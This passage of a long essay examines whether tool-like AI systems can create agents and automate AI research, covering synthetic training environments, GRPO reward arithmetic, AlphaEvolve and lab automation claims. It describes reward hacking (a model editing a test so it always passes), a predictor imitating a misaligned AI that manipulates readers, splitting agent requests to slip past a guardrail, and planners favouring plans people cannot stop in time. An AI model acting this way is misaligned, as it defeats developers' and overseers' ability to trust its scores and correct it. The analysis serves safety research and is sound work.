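One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and there are further limits on the restaurants' ratings and the price of the afternoon's attraction. Finding such a trip takes a long search, but a short program can check whether a proposed trip meets the conditions.

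This difference lets a model set tasks that it usually can't do. On 50 of the general tasks, the DeepSeek model that created them succeeded only 12% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 62% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

DeepSeek also tested whether practice in these invented environments transfers. It took a version of V3.2 that had learned only from examples and gave it reinforcement learning on the synthetic general tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use. Reinforcement learning on only search and coding tasks produced no such improvement. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about using tools from the invented environments, although the tests are much tidier than most jobs.

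Wang and colleagues built a similar system in the open. They started with the names of 100 popular websites and used a language model to expand them into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, with ten tasks each. For each scenario, the model designed a database, filled it with sample records, and wrote tools and checking code. The full set has 35,062 tools, and the average environment has nearly 2,000 lines of code. With GPT-5, the work cost about $57 per 100 samples, or less than $600 for the full set if each sample is one environment. Agents trained only in these environments did well on three benchmarks that the environments weren't designed for.

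*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further step, in which DeepSeek trained the model to build better tasks. The reward depended on whether a task was difficult and whether its description, environment and scoring rule were consistent with each other. DeepSeek left its training algorithm largely unchanged and credits improvements in data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage. This is the company's own judgement. If it is right, the part of training where models help most also produced the improvement, which bears directly on premise 2.

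For pretraining, however, the same company removed model-written text that added little information, including output from weaker models. It warns that such text mostly repeats what is already in the data and may do harm over a long training run.

Instead of coding a tool, developers can also ask a language model to imitate it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses this method because live tools limit how often an agent can call them and are unreliable at large scale. A model reads the tool's documentation and the history so far, checks that the agent's request has the right form, and invents a realistic reply. Another model plays the user and sees only the agent's final replies. But *EnvFactory* (2026) warns that these simulations often contain invented facts, so an agent's training may not carry over to real use. Wang and colleagues share this concern and add that simulation is expensive because every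 step may require another model call.

Models also help write many of the tools that agents use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools on 19,388 servers, which are small programs that connect agents to software. It found signs of AI help in 28% of the servers, which held 36% of the tools. Among newly created servers, the share with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

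These figures probably miss many cases, because Stein counted only clearly labelled traces, such as a coding assistant's name in a project's history. A tool counted if it had a single trace, so the figures don't measure how much of it the AI wrote. The study covers tools that developers published for general use, not training environments. But the two overlap, because Moonshot took thousands of real tools from GitHub and *K2-Horizon* used servers from Smithery, and these were Stein's two main sources.

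### From sixteen attempts to a training signal

Planting a bug is one of the simplest ways to create a coding task. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) lists fault injection among its methods for creating new tasks from working environments. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another system in which agents deliberately break command-line environments.

Suppose a shop's program gives a discount on orders of 100 items or more. A model changes the rule to "more than 100" and writes a test that checks whether an order of exactly 100 items gets the discount. Ordinary software then checks the task by running the tests on both versions of the program. The new test should fail on the broken version and pass on the original, while the tests of other features should pass on both. DeepSeek applies a similar rule to real bugs, requiring that the known repair make at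 least one failing test pass without breaking any others.

A second model now receives a customer's complaint and tries 16 times to fix the program, each time in a fresh copy. Four attempts pass all the tests and score 1, and the other twelve score 0.

A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares each score with the rest of its group. The mean here is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. In the original version of the method, an attempt's training signal, called its *advantage*, is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

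pass: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73

failure: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58

The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that increases

(1/16) × Σ *A*ᵢ log π(attempt *i*),

where *A*ᵢ is the advantage of attempt *i* and π is the probability the model gives to the words and commands in that attempt. The successful attempts become more likely and the failed ones less likely. Practical versions also limit how far a single update can change these probabilities.

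The signal applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless command in a successful repair gets the same +1.73 as the command that fixed the bug. Over many attempts, useful commands should appear more often among the successes, and the signals for pointless ones should roughly cancel out. Nobody has to show the model a correct repair or explain why an attempt failed.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the same attempts would get +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing gives more weight to rare successes. If only one of 16 attempts had passed, it would have got +3.87 with the division and +0.94 without it.

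If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore want tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Moonshot picks problems of moderate difficulty, and DeepSeek discarded general tasks that its model couldn't solve in 100 tries. At a 1% success rate, a group of 16 attempts would include at least one success only about 15% of the time. As the model improves, more tasks become too easy, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones, which makes automatic task-writing especially useful.

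### When the score is wrong

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. If one of the twelve failed attempts had instead edited the discount test so that it always passed, five attempts would score 1, each with an advantage of about +1.48. Training would then reinforce the cheat as strongly as each of the four honest repairs. On a harder task where only the cheat passed, its advantage would be +3.87.

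An error in a scoring rule is worse than random noise because training rewards any behaviour that exploits it. One possible result is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of returning the values that a test expected. A generated environment may contain many such errors, and nobody is likely to read the code of all 1,000 environments.

DeepSeek uses several agents to build and check each coding task in V4.1-Flash's training. One agent designs the task and another builds it, removing any traces that would reveal the solution. Several agents then attempt it, and an independent inspector reads their attempts, looking for factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions and opportunities to cheat. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and the inspection starts again. DeepSeek re-examines tasks when it uses them in later training, since new attempts can reveal faults that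 earlier ones didn't. Moonshot has a separate check for answers containing false claims that an instruction was followed.

A scoring program can also reject good work. Wang and colleagues point out that the developers of several well-known benchmarks, including τ²-Bench, had to correct tests that scored agents incorrectly. In their own environments, a program compares the database before and after an attempt. A language model then uses this comparison and the agent's actions to classify the attempt as completed, partly completed, failed because of an agent error, or failed because the environment was faulty. This prevents a timeout from counting as the agent's mistake, but it makes the score depend on a model's judgement again.

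Model graders have biases. When Zheng and colleagues tested language models as judges in 2023, they found that swapping the order of two answers could change the verdict and that the judges tended to prefer longer answers. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to write at length, because the judge's bias becomes part of the reward. Having a second model check the grader helps only if the two make different mistakes, which is doubtful when they come from the same company or are copies of the same model.

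### Which roles need agency

A grader usually needs no agency. It receives an answer and a rubric and returns a score, and it needs no preference about how developers use that score. The model in *Constitutional AI* was tool-like as a grader. Some newer graders search the web before scoring, which makes them weakly agentic, but they stop once they return a score.

A model can also write a task just by returning text, but a demonstration requires something to carry out the steps. When a model acts as the agent to produce Kimi K2's training data, it is weakly agentic during that task. Working backwards from valid tool calls can reduce the need for a model to act as the agent, because ordinary software can run the calls.

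Environment-building shows most clearly that developers can choose between tool-like systems and agents. Wang and colleagues prompt a model for each part of an environment in a fixed order. Ordinary software runs the resulting code and, if it fails, sends the error message back to the model for correction, up to five times. The model only supplies text at each step, so a tool-like system can do this work. DeepSeek gives the job to agents that can search the web and run commands, though they stop when the environment works. Agents probably suit real software projects better, because getting an unfamiliar program to run takes trial and error.

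A model doesn't need strong agency to grade outputs, generate data or build environments. So far, the models trained this way also mostly carry out bounded tasks. These pipelines are therefore evidence that tool-like and weakly agentic systems can help build more capable weak agents, and weaker evidence that they can help build strong ones. But the same methods also work on longer tasks. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash kept improving at very long tasks when trained with up to a million tokens of text in view. A developer who wanted an agent to pursue a project for months could use models to build longer environments in the same way, although attempts would take longer and reliable scores would be harder to define.

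### What people still supply

People still design these pipelines, choose the training method and decide which abilities to reward. They also wrote much of the raw material. DeepSeek's software tasks come from bug reports and fixes that programmers posted on GitHub, and a model that writes a travel task gets its hotel and restaurant data from websites.

Moonshot's staff wrote some of Kimi K2's rubrics and complex instructions. They also wrote the first examples of harmful requests, which a model then varied to create more sophisticated attacks. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek asked employees and outside partners to use the model in their daily work. Some volunteered records of their sessions, and employees also reported failures, which the pipeline turned into new environments.

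The amount of human work depends on how much the model already knows about the job. Wang and colleagues needed little more than 100 website names, because the model already knew online shops and travel sites from the web. In the semiconductor industry, where useful data are scarce, *Micius-Flash* (2026) starts from real work scenarios that experts have reviewed. Its pipeline automatically turns them into environments and tasks. DeepSeek says more generally that its own models' ability to construct their own training tasks is "far from perfect".

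## Whether the output of a non-agent can be an agent

Developers who use models to write tasks and environments get what they asked for. Several writers have argued that a system without goals could also give people an agent they didn't ask for, because an agent would be the best answer to their question.

A non-agent can almost certainly produce an agent. An agent's source code is text, so a system that outputs text can output that code, and Tallinn's master program would be only a few lines long. Training is an even clearer example. The procedure that adjusts a network's parameters is a repeated calculation with no goals of its own, and developers have used it to produce all of today's leading agents. It is much less clear how often a tool would produce an agent unprompted, and whether its users would notice in time.

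### The highest-scoring plan

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made the argument in a short post, *Tools want to become agents* (2014). He imagines somebody asking a tool for the best realistic plan to reach a goal, using only the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which is intelligent and may be able to improve itself. Armstrong concludes that for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

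Suppose a newspaper asks a planner how to gain 100,000 subscribers in a year with a budget of $1 million. The planner might rank its options like this (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Spend the money on advertising | 20% |
| Hire a sales team | 30% |
| Ask the planner what to do every week, and do it | 55% |
| Give the planner the bank account and let it act until it reaches the target | 72% |

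Karnofsky's program would score each plan, keep the best one and report it. Nothing in the program refers to the planner's own future. The agent ranks first only because its score, 72, is the highest, and it might also rank first if the newspaper asked how to plant a million trees.

The winning plan may not look like the last row. Armstrong points out that a complicated plan could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or copy the tool's software into an agent's design. He also counts the third row as an indirect way of making an agent, since the staff would carry out whatever the planner chose.

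One reader objected that a tool instructed to do something "and stop" would not create an agent, because an agent would carry on. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't restrict what the plan contains. He is right, because the planner can stop running as soon as it has printed the last row of the table.

The word "want" in Armstrong's title is misleading, however. He also suggests that a tool might hide the fact that its plan would make it an agent, but he says this depends on the preferences its programmers gave it. The planner can rank the agent first without such preferences, but only if it counts itself among the available resources, predicts that it would do well as an agent, and uses a score that ignores the risks of agents. The newspaper could change that score. If it subtracts ten points for every percentage point of predicted risk of a disaster,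 and the planner puts that risk at 3% for the agent and 0.5% for weekly advice, the agent's score falls to 72 − 30 = 42 and weekly advice wins with 55 − 5 = 50. This penalty works only for dangers that somebody has thought to include and that the planner estimates correctly.

Armstrong wrote in the comments that his claim certainly held in a toy example, and the question was how far it generalised. A reader replied that future tools might well develop gradually from earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents. Running a capable planner as an agent was hypothetical in 2014, but companies now sell agents, so a planner could recommend one without inventing it.

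### Planners that write programs

Karnofsky's sketch goes through every possible action. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner for harder problems would need clever shortcuts, and finding them can take years of research.

Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube, which has about 43 quintillion positions. A computer checking a billion positions per second would need almost 1,400 years to check them all. It took researchers 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 moves or fewer. They had to understand the puzzle's structure, rather than rely on intuition, and then write a program that worked quite differently from a human mind. Yudkowsky concludes that a planner able to beat humanity's best solutions would have to do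 original computer science and write its own code.

Many of the programs it wrote would be *optimizers*, meaning they search through possibilities for those that score well. But a program that solves the Cube stops when it has a solution, so the example gives little reason to expect *strong agents*. It is better evidence against Karnofsky's hope that a powerful tool could consist of a few simple parts that its makers understand.

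The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treats a powerful tool as a search process, and worries that a strong enough search would cause many of the same problems as an agent. The risk depends largely on what the program searches through. A route-finder can't return an agent, however powerful it is, because it considers only routes, but a planner that considers every possible program can. The risk also depends on how the program scores the options. If it looks for the most accurate description of a plan's consequences, a description doesn't score higher for changing the world.

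### A script for getting paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, tells a story about a language model that has no goals and no memory. Each pass through the network is worth about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, it returns a short script that would:

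1. ask the model for a list of ideas;
2. ask the model for code to carry out each idea;
3. run the code.

The script is a small agent that closely resembles Tallinn's master program. The model only had to know that programs can call language models, and that this might be a good way to get paperclips, to write it. The owner reads the script, realises that it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and decides not to run it.

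Veedrac then imagines what could happen if the owner ran the script. It might crash or order too many paperclips. But copies of the model might also detect that they were badly coordinated and write code to keep shared records and improve one another's instructions. They could spread across the owner's computers until the collection behaved like a self-improving agent, although the model itself was no smarter than before.

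Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, because it can suggest calling a different model. If the owner asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice might lead to self-replicating machines that could also kill everyone. If the model only helps improve computers, somebody else may find it easier to build a dangerous AI, which is the deferral argument again. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from very good answers to general questions, and that those answers include agents because agents are so effective at getting things done.

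The first half of the story is now realistic, since programmers routinely run models in loops like this one. The second half requires code to succeed many times in a row, and Veedrac admits that the code might fail. A commenter on the Alignment Forum complained that the essay presented an intuition as an argument and treated agency as independent of the power to optimize, which the commenter thought clearly false. Veedrac also grants that people can hold back more easily when no agent is involved, as the owner does by refusing to run the script.

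The story also depends on the model giving good answers. Its makers had tuned it to be helpful, but a pure predictor returns a likely continuation of a text, often a mediocre one.

### Imitating a future author

A pure predictor could still produce the work of an agent if it inferred that an agent was the likely author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this possibility, treating a prompt as evidence about the world. The predictor infers what kind of world would contain that text, then predicts how the text would continue.

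Changing how a prompt is framed can improve a model's answers. When given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution existed. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction claiming to offer one. A stronger predictor might be able to continue a report from 2050, giving today's researchers some of the results early.

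But the better the work in the prompt, the less likely a human wrote it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer.

Suppose a predictor thinks there is a 50% chance that people will publish a modest advance in AI safety next year, and a 0.01% chance that they will publish a complete solution. It also thinks there is a 0.2% chance that a powerful AI will exist and publish whatever researchers are hoping to see. The probability that the AI is the author is then:

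modest advance: 0.2/(50 + 0.2) ≈ 0.4%

complete solution: 0.2/(0.01 + 0.2) ≈ 95%

If asked for the complete solution, the predictor will probably write what it expects the AI to write. If that AI would be misaligned, the text could be an attempt to manipulate its readers, such as a design for a dangerous agent with a convincing argument that it is safe. The predictor could produce this without having bad intentions or being as intelligent as the AI it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher who tries hard to say what a malign superintelligence would say. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human.

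So predicting the future is safe mainly in worlds where future AI will probably be safe anyway. The team considered several ways around this problem. Users could describe a world in which AI progress had stopped, for example after a nuclear war that some safety researchers survived. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data. But the predictor might still assign some probability to a powerful AI already existing and faking the evidence, or persuading people to write what it wanted. Users could also divide the research into many short predictions, each with a lower risk. But if each prediction had a 1% chance of imitating a malign AI, and the chances were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 predictions did so.

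The team's simplest advice is to ask a predictor for less advanced work. They think careful prompting could safely get human-level and slightly superhuman work from it, but nothing beyond what any human society could conceivably produce. Their argument is almost entirely theoretical, and they are unsure whether it applies to models after reinforcement learning. LawZero's Scientist AI would avoid part of the problem if its labelling works, because it judges whether statements are true instead of continuing documents.

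### When users ask for an agent

People could limit a tool's answers to probabilities, or limit its plans to steps that humans carry out. They could also inspect each answer before using it, or use a guardrail to estimate the harm of releasing it. These safeguards are least effective when users want an agent.

A system that can answer only with probabilities can still be used to write an agent. A pretrained language model gives only probabilities, and ordinary software turns them into text by choosing one token after another. That text can be an agent's code. A user could do something similar with a system that only judges statements, by asking how likely a program is to work given how it starts. Checking 50 candidates for each of 10,000 tokens would take 500,000 questions, which is a lot to type by hand, but a script could send them.

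Restricting the tool's plans to steps a human could carry out also fails to prevent a plan from producing an agent, since a human can type a program. A rule against plans that involve writing software would prevent this, but it would also make the tool useless for most AI research. Inspecting the design doesn't prevent it either when the inspector is the person who ordered the design.

A guardrail is the most promising of the four because it can block a user's request, but it works only while somebody other than the user controls it. It also has to detect dangerous requests, which is hard because most parts of an agent are ordinary software, such as a loop, a database for its memory and a connection to a web browser. A user could ask for these parts one at a time. A guardrail strict enough to block every such request would also block much harmless programming.

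The deferral argument relies only on this case, because its third premise is about developers who want agents. It does not depend on whether Armstrong and Veedrac are right about tools proposing agents unprompted. If they are right, the problem also affects careful developers who never wanted an agent.

### When nobody asks for one

Users who don't want an agent will cooperate with the remedies. If the newspaper asks only for the probability that its own advertising plan will succeed, the answer is a number and contains no program. The newspaper then has to think of the plans itself, and if it asks another AI to suggest them, those plans can include an agent. A number can also do harm by changing what people do. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor might learn to favour forecasts that make the world more predictable. They note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones,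 so the predictor could come to favour forecasts that lead to deaths.

Limiting plans to human steps would remove the last row of the newspaper's table and leave weekly advice at the top. This is an improvement because the staff can stop following the advice. Armstrong's earlier post, *Tools versus agents* (2012), gives the example of a plan to kill a list of people one by one. An agent could carry it out, but humans would become suspicious after the first few deaths and refuse to go on. But a planner able to predict such refusals would give higher scores to plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late, and to plans that keep bringing people back for more advice.

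Drexler's rule, which scores advice as if the client will follow it, would remove the advantage of seductive plans. The planner could then list the murderous plan openly, and people would reject it. But the rule wouldn't lower the agent's rank in the newspaper's table, because the predicted 72% already assumes that the newspaper follows the plan.

Inspection works well when the answer is short and clear, as in Veedrac's story. A guardrail would also be easier to keep in place here, since the user has no reason to switch it off.

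No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often models design or write agents for people who didn't ask for them, although one may have gone unnoticed. The nearest evidence is in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), which found that models recommended AI-related options disproportionately often to people seeking advice on various subjects, and that proprietary models did so almost every time. The models also overestimated the salaries of AI jobs compared with closely matched jobs outside AI.

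Recommending AI as a choice is very different from writing an agent. But the result suggests that a tool might propose an agent out of bias even when another plan would work better, a cause Armstrong didn't consider. Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost by giving models thousands of ordinary requests for plans and programs and counting how many of the answers included an agent.

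### When users can't tell

Armstrong's 2012 post gives a reason to doubt that inspection will keep working. The best plan for a difficult goal is unlikely to be as plain as "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases". It may be a long sequence of commands to type, so people would have to rely on the tool's summary of what the commands do. They can't easily train the tool to write good summaries, because they can't judge a summary of something they don't understand. They could practise on small problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong thought would be a weak safeguard but better than nothing.

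Yudkowsky makes a similar point about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. The full reason for one of its moves was a search through billions of possible move sequences, which no person could follow. Scoring a planner on how well people understand its reports can cause new problems. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner answers that the patient will soon die of it and that nothing can be done. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

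One reader of Armstrong's post objected that he had assumed nobody could see how the tool worked. Many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read, and simpler AI systems might monitor the more complex ones. Today's neural networks are much harder to read, but their owners can still require them to write clear programs. Owners could refuse to run code that reviewers don't understand, but they would lose some of the tool's best answers, and rivals might not accept that loss.

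Restricting plans to human steps gives less protection here, because people can understand every step and still miss what the steps produce together. A hundred engineers could each write a harmless part of a program without any of them knowing that the whole program is an agent.

Probabilities become more useful here, since people could ask a separate predictor what an unfamiliar program would do if they ran it. A guardrail would check the program the same way. The predictor would have to understand code that its users can't, and a predictor built from the same model that wrote the code might overlook the same problem. People would also have to ask about the right events. A guardrail that checks only for injuries and financial losses over the next month could approve a strong agent that does nothing harmful for a year. A better test would be to ask whether the program would keep pursuing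 a goal after finishing its task.

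## Whether automated AI research needs agents

A tool that writes an agent's code on request does only a small part of the work of building a strong agent. The work also includes finding better training methods, testing them in thousands of experiments and making them efficient enough to use at full scale. If only agents could automate this research, tool-like systems would speed it up less than premise 2 of the deferral argument requires, and a laboratory that refused to use agents would fall behind its rivals. If tool-like systems can automate it, premise 2 could hold even before anyone has built a strong agent.

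### A model inside a fixed loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a research system near the tool end of the scale. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, call it a coding agent, but the language models in it only suggest changes to programs. Ordinary software does nearly everything else, in the same order every time. In simplified form:

```
repeat until the computing budget runs out:
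    parent, examples = choose programs from the database
    edit  = model(problem, parent, examples)
    child = apply edit to parent
    score = evaluate(child)
    add child and score to the database
```

The user describes the problem, supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes the `evaluate` function, which runs a program and returns one or more numbers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the evaluator determining which programs are fit.

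One of the white paper's examples is AI research on a very small scale, in which the program to be improved trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version of the program, whose classifier labeled 79.6% of images correctly, and the current version, whose classifier labeled 86.2% correctly. The model suggests a larger network and a different training rule, explains why, and writes the code changes. The software then applies the changes, trains the new classifier and records its accuracy.

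The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't get stuck on small variations of one idea. Evaluating a single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, so evaluation can also happen in stages, starting with tests that need little computing and running more demanding ones only on programs that pass.

The model doesn't need a desire for a better classifier for this process to work. Each call begins with a prompt and ends with a suggested edit, and the database stores the results for later calls. The complete system is weakly agentic because it persistently pursues a higher score, but it stops when its budget runs out and has no further plans for the program it found. In the commercial version, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, each program passes through the same four states (initialized, generating, evaluating and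 completed), and its code runs in an isolated test environment.

Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve performed better with stronger language models. So a developer can get more research out of a loop like this by improving the model's suggestions, without giving the model more freedom to act.

### What the loop has found

Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models that supplies AlphaEvolve's suggestions. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Running 23% faster saves about 19% of the routine's own time, so the two figures are consistent if the routine took up only about 5% of training time.

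According to the announcement, a scheduling rule also recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and a low-level routine used in many language models ran up to 32.5% faster. Work on such routines used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. These are Google's own figures, and each gain is small compared with the cost of training a model. The gains are still direct evidence for premise 2, because a system with no lasting goals helped to train its own successors.

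The loop can also produce original results. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that, applied repeatedly, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

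Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the AlphaEvolve system as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken months of human effort. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google made the system generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the original offer by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

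Other developers have built similar loops. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites a later system, EvoX, whose subtitle, "Meta-Evolution for Automated Discovery", suggests that it also evolves parts of the search process. AlphaEvolve already had a similar option, in which the model proposes instructions for its own prompts and the system keeps the ones that work. A loop can therefore improve some of its own components while its basic sequence of steps stays fixed.

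### Agents inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI rely much more on agents that choose their own steps. Most of the evidence about their work comes from the companies' own measurements.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated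 R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, points out that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real training speed-ups, since they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. The task also closely resembles AlphaEvolve's, because Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, while people set the goal and the correctness test in advance.

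Another of Anthropic's experiments gave the agents more freedom. The problem was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was the share of a gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

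In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on internal records such as Slack messages.

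OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September 2026, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The claim again rests on the company's own measurements. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that agents did 3.1 days of work for each human workday, and notes that this measures how much OpenAI delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reproduces a chart in which OpenAI reports increases in every category of research activity since the start of the year.

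The agents in these examples mostly worked on tasks that people had defined, which makes them weakly agentic. Their success is evidence that weakly agentic systems are useful in AI research, but it doesn't show that the research needs strongly agentic ones.

### What it costs to keep people involved

Keeping people in the process takes time, and Gwern's formula for the trading firm gives an idea of how much. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, and people need 10 of them to choose the question and judge the results. If tools do the other 90 days' work 20 times faster, that part takes 4.5 days and the whole cycle takes 14.5. The speed-up is

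1 / (0.10 + 0.90/20) = 1/0.145 ≈ 6.9.

Without the human steps, the whole cycle would be 20 times faster and take 5 days. If those steps remain, people do no more work than before, but their work takes up 69% of the cycle's time. The table gives the speed-up for other human shares and for faster tools.

| Human share of the original cycle | Tools 20 times faster | Tools 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
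| none | 20 | 100 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The pressure to remove people therefore grows as the tools improve. Suppose human steps make up 10% of a laboratory's work. If its tools make the rest 20 times faster, the laboratory is 2.9 times slower than a rival with the same tools and no human steps. If they make the rest 100 times faster, it is nearly 11 times slower.

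A laboratory can recover some of this loss by running several projects at once, so that people judge one while machines work on another. Each project would still take 14.5 days, but a team that spends 10 of those days on its own part of the work could finish a project every 10 days. But better tools can also create more work for people. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much code. If extra reviewing raised the human part of the cycle from 10 days to 20, the speed-up would fall from 6.9 to about 4.1.

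But removing people from a cycle is different from putting an agent in charge of it. AlphaEvolve runs thousands of trials without a person approving each one. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks every proposed code change for defects. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Such a reviewer can be tool-like, since it only has to read a change and report any defects. The calculation measures the delay caused by waiting for people, and a laboratory could avoid much of that delay by automating more judgements, as Drexler proposed, without giving any system a lasting goal.

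### Choosing problems and judging results

Some judgements are hard to automate in this way. AlphaEvolve can't begin until somebody has written a scoring function, and Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require manual experiments. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains that customers of the cloud service must supply the evaluator themselves. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes specialists who spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. They often couldn't specify what they wanted until they had seen some results.

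Judging an unclear result is partly a matter of statistics, which a fixed program can handle. Suppose a model trained with a new method completes 63% of 200 test tasks, and one trained with the old method completes 61%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.63 × 0.37/200 + 0.61 × 0.39/200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points, so the 2-point improvement could easily be chance. A program could order more tests automatically. It would need about 4,700 tasks for each method to bring the standard error down to 1 point. But no number of extra tasks would reveal whether the test measures the right ability in the first place. If the developers want a model that can manage a project for months and the tasks take ten minutes, even a large and certain improvement might be worthless.

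Anthropic says that people still have an advantage in deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It tried to measure part of this by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

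These numbers overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test's design is more informative about agency than its scores. Each model read a record of the work and returned a proposal, which is all a tool-like system does. If the proposals became as good as an expert's, a laboratory could request one at every decision.

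Epoch AI has suggested dividing AI research into a standard list of tasks, with "deciding what experiment to run next" as one possible entry. Choosing a research problem could be another. A funding panel ranks proposals according to the funder's aims without having to pursue any of the projects itself, and a tool-like system could do the same with aims that people had written down. It might do this badly, because there is little feedback to learn from when it may take years to see whether a problem was worth choosing. An agent would have just as little feedback, so this is a weak reason to prefer one.

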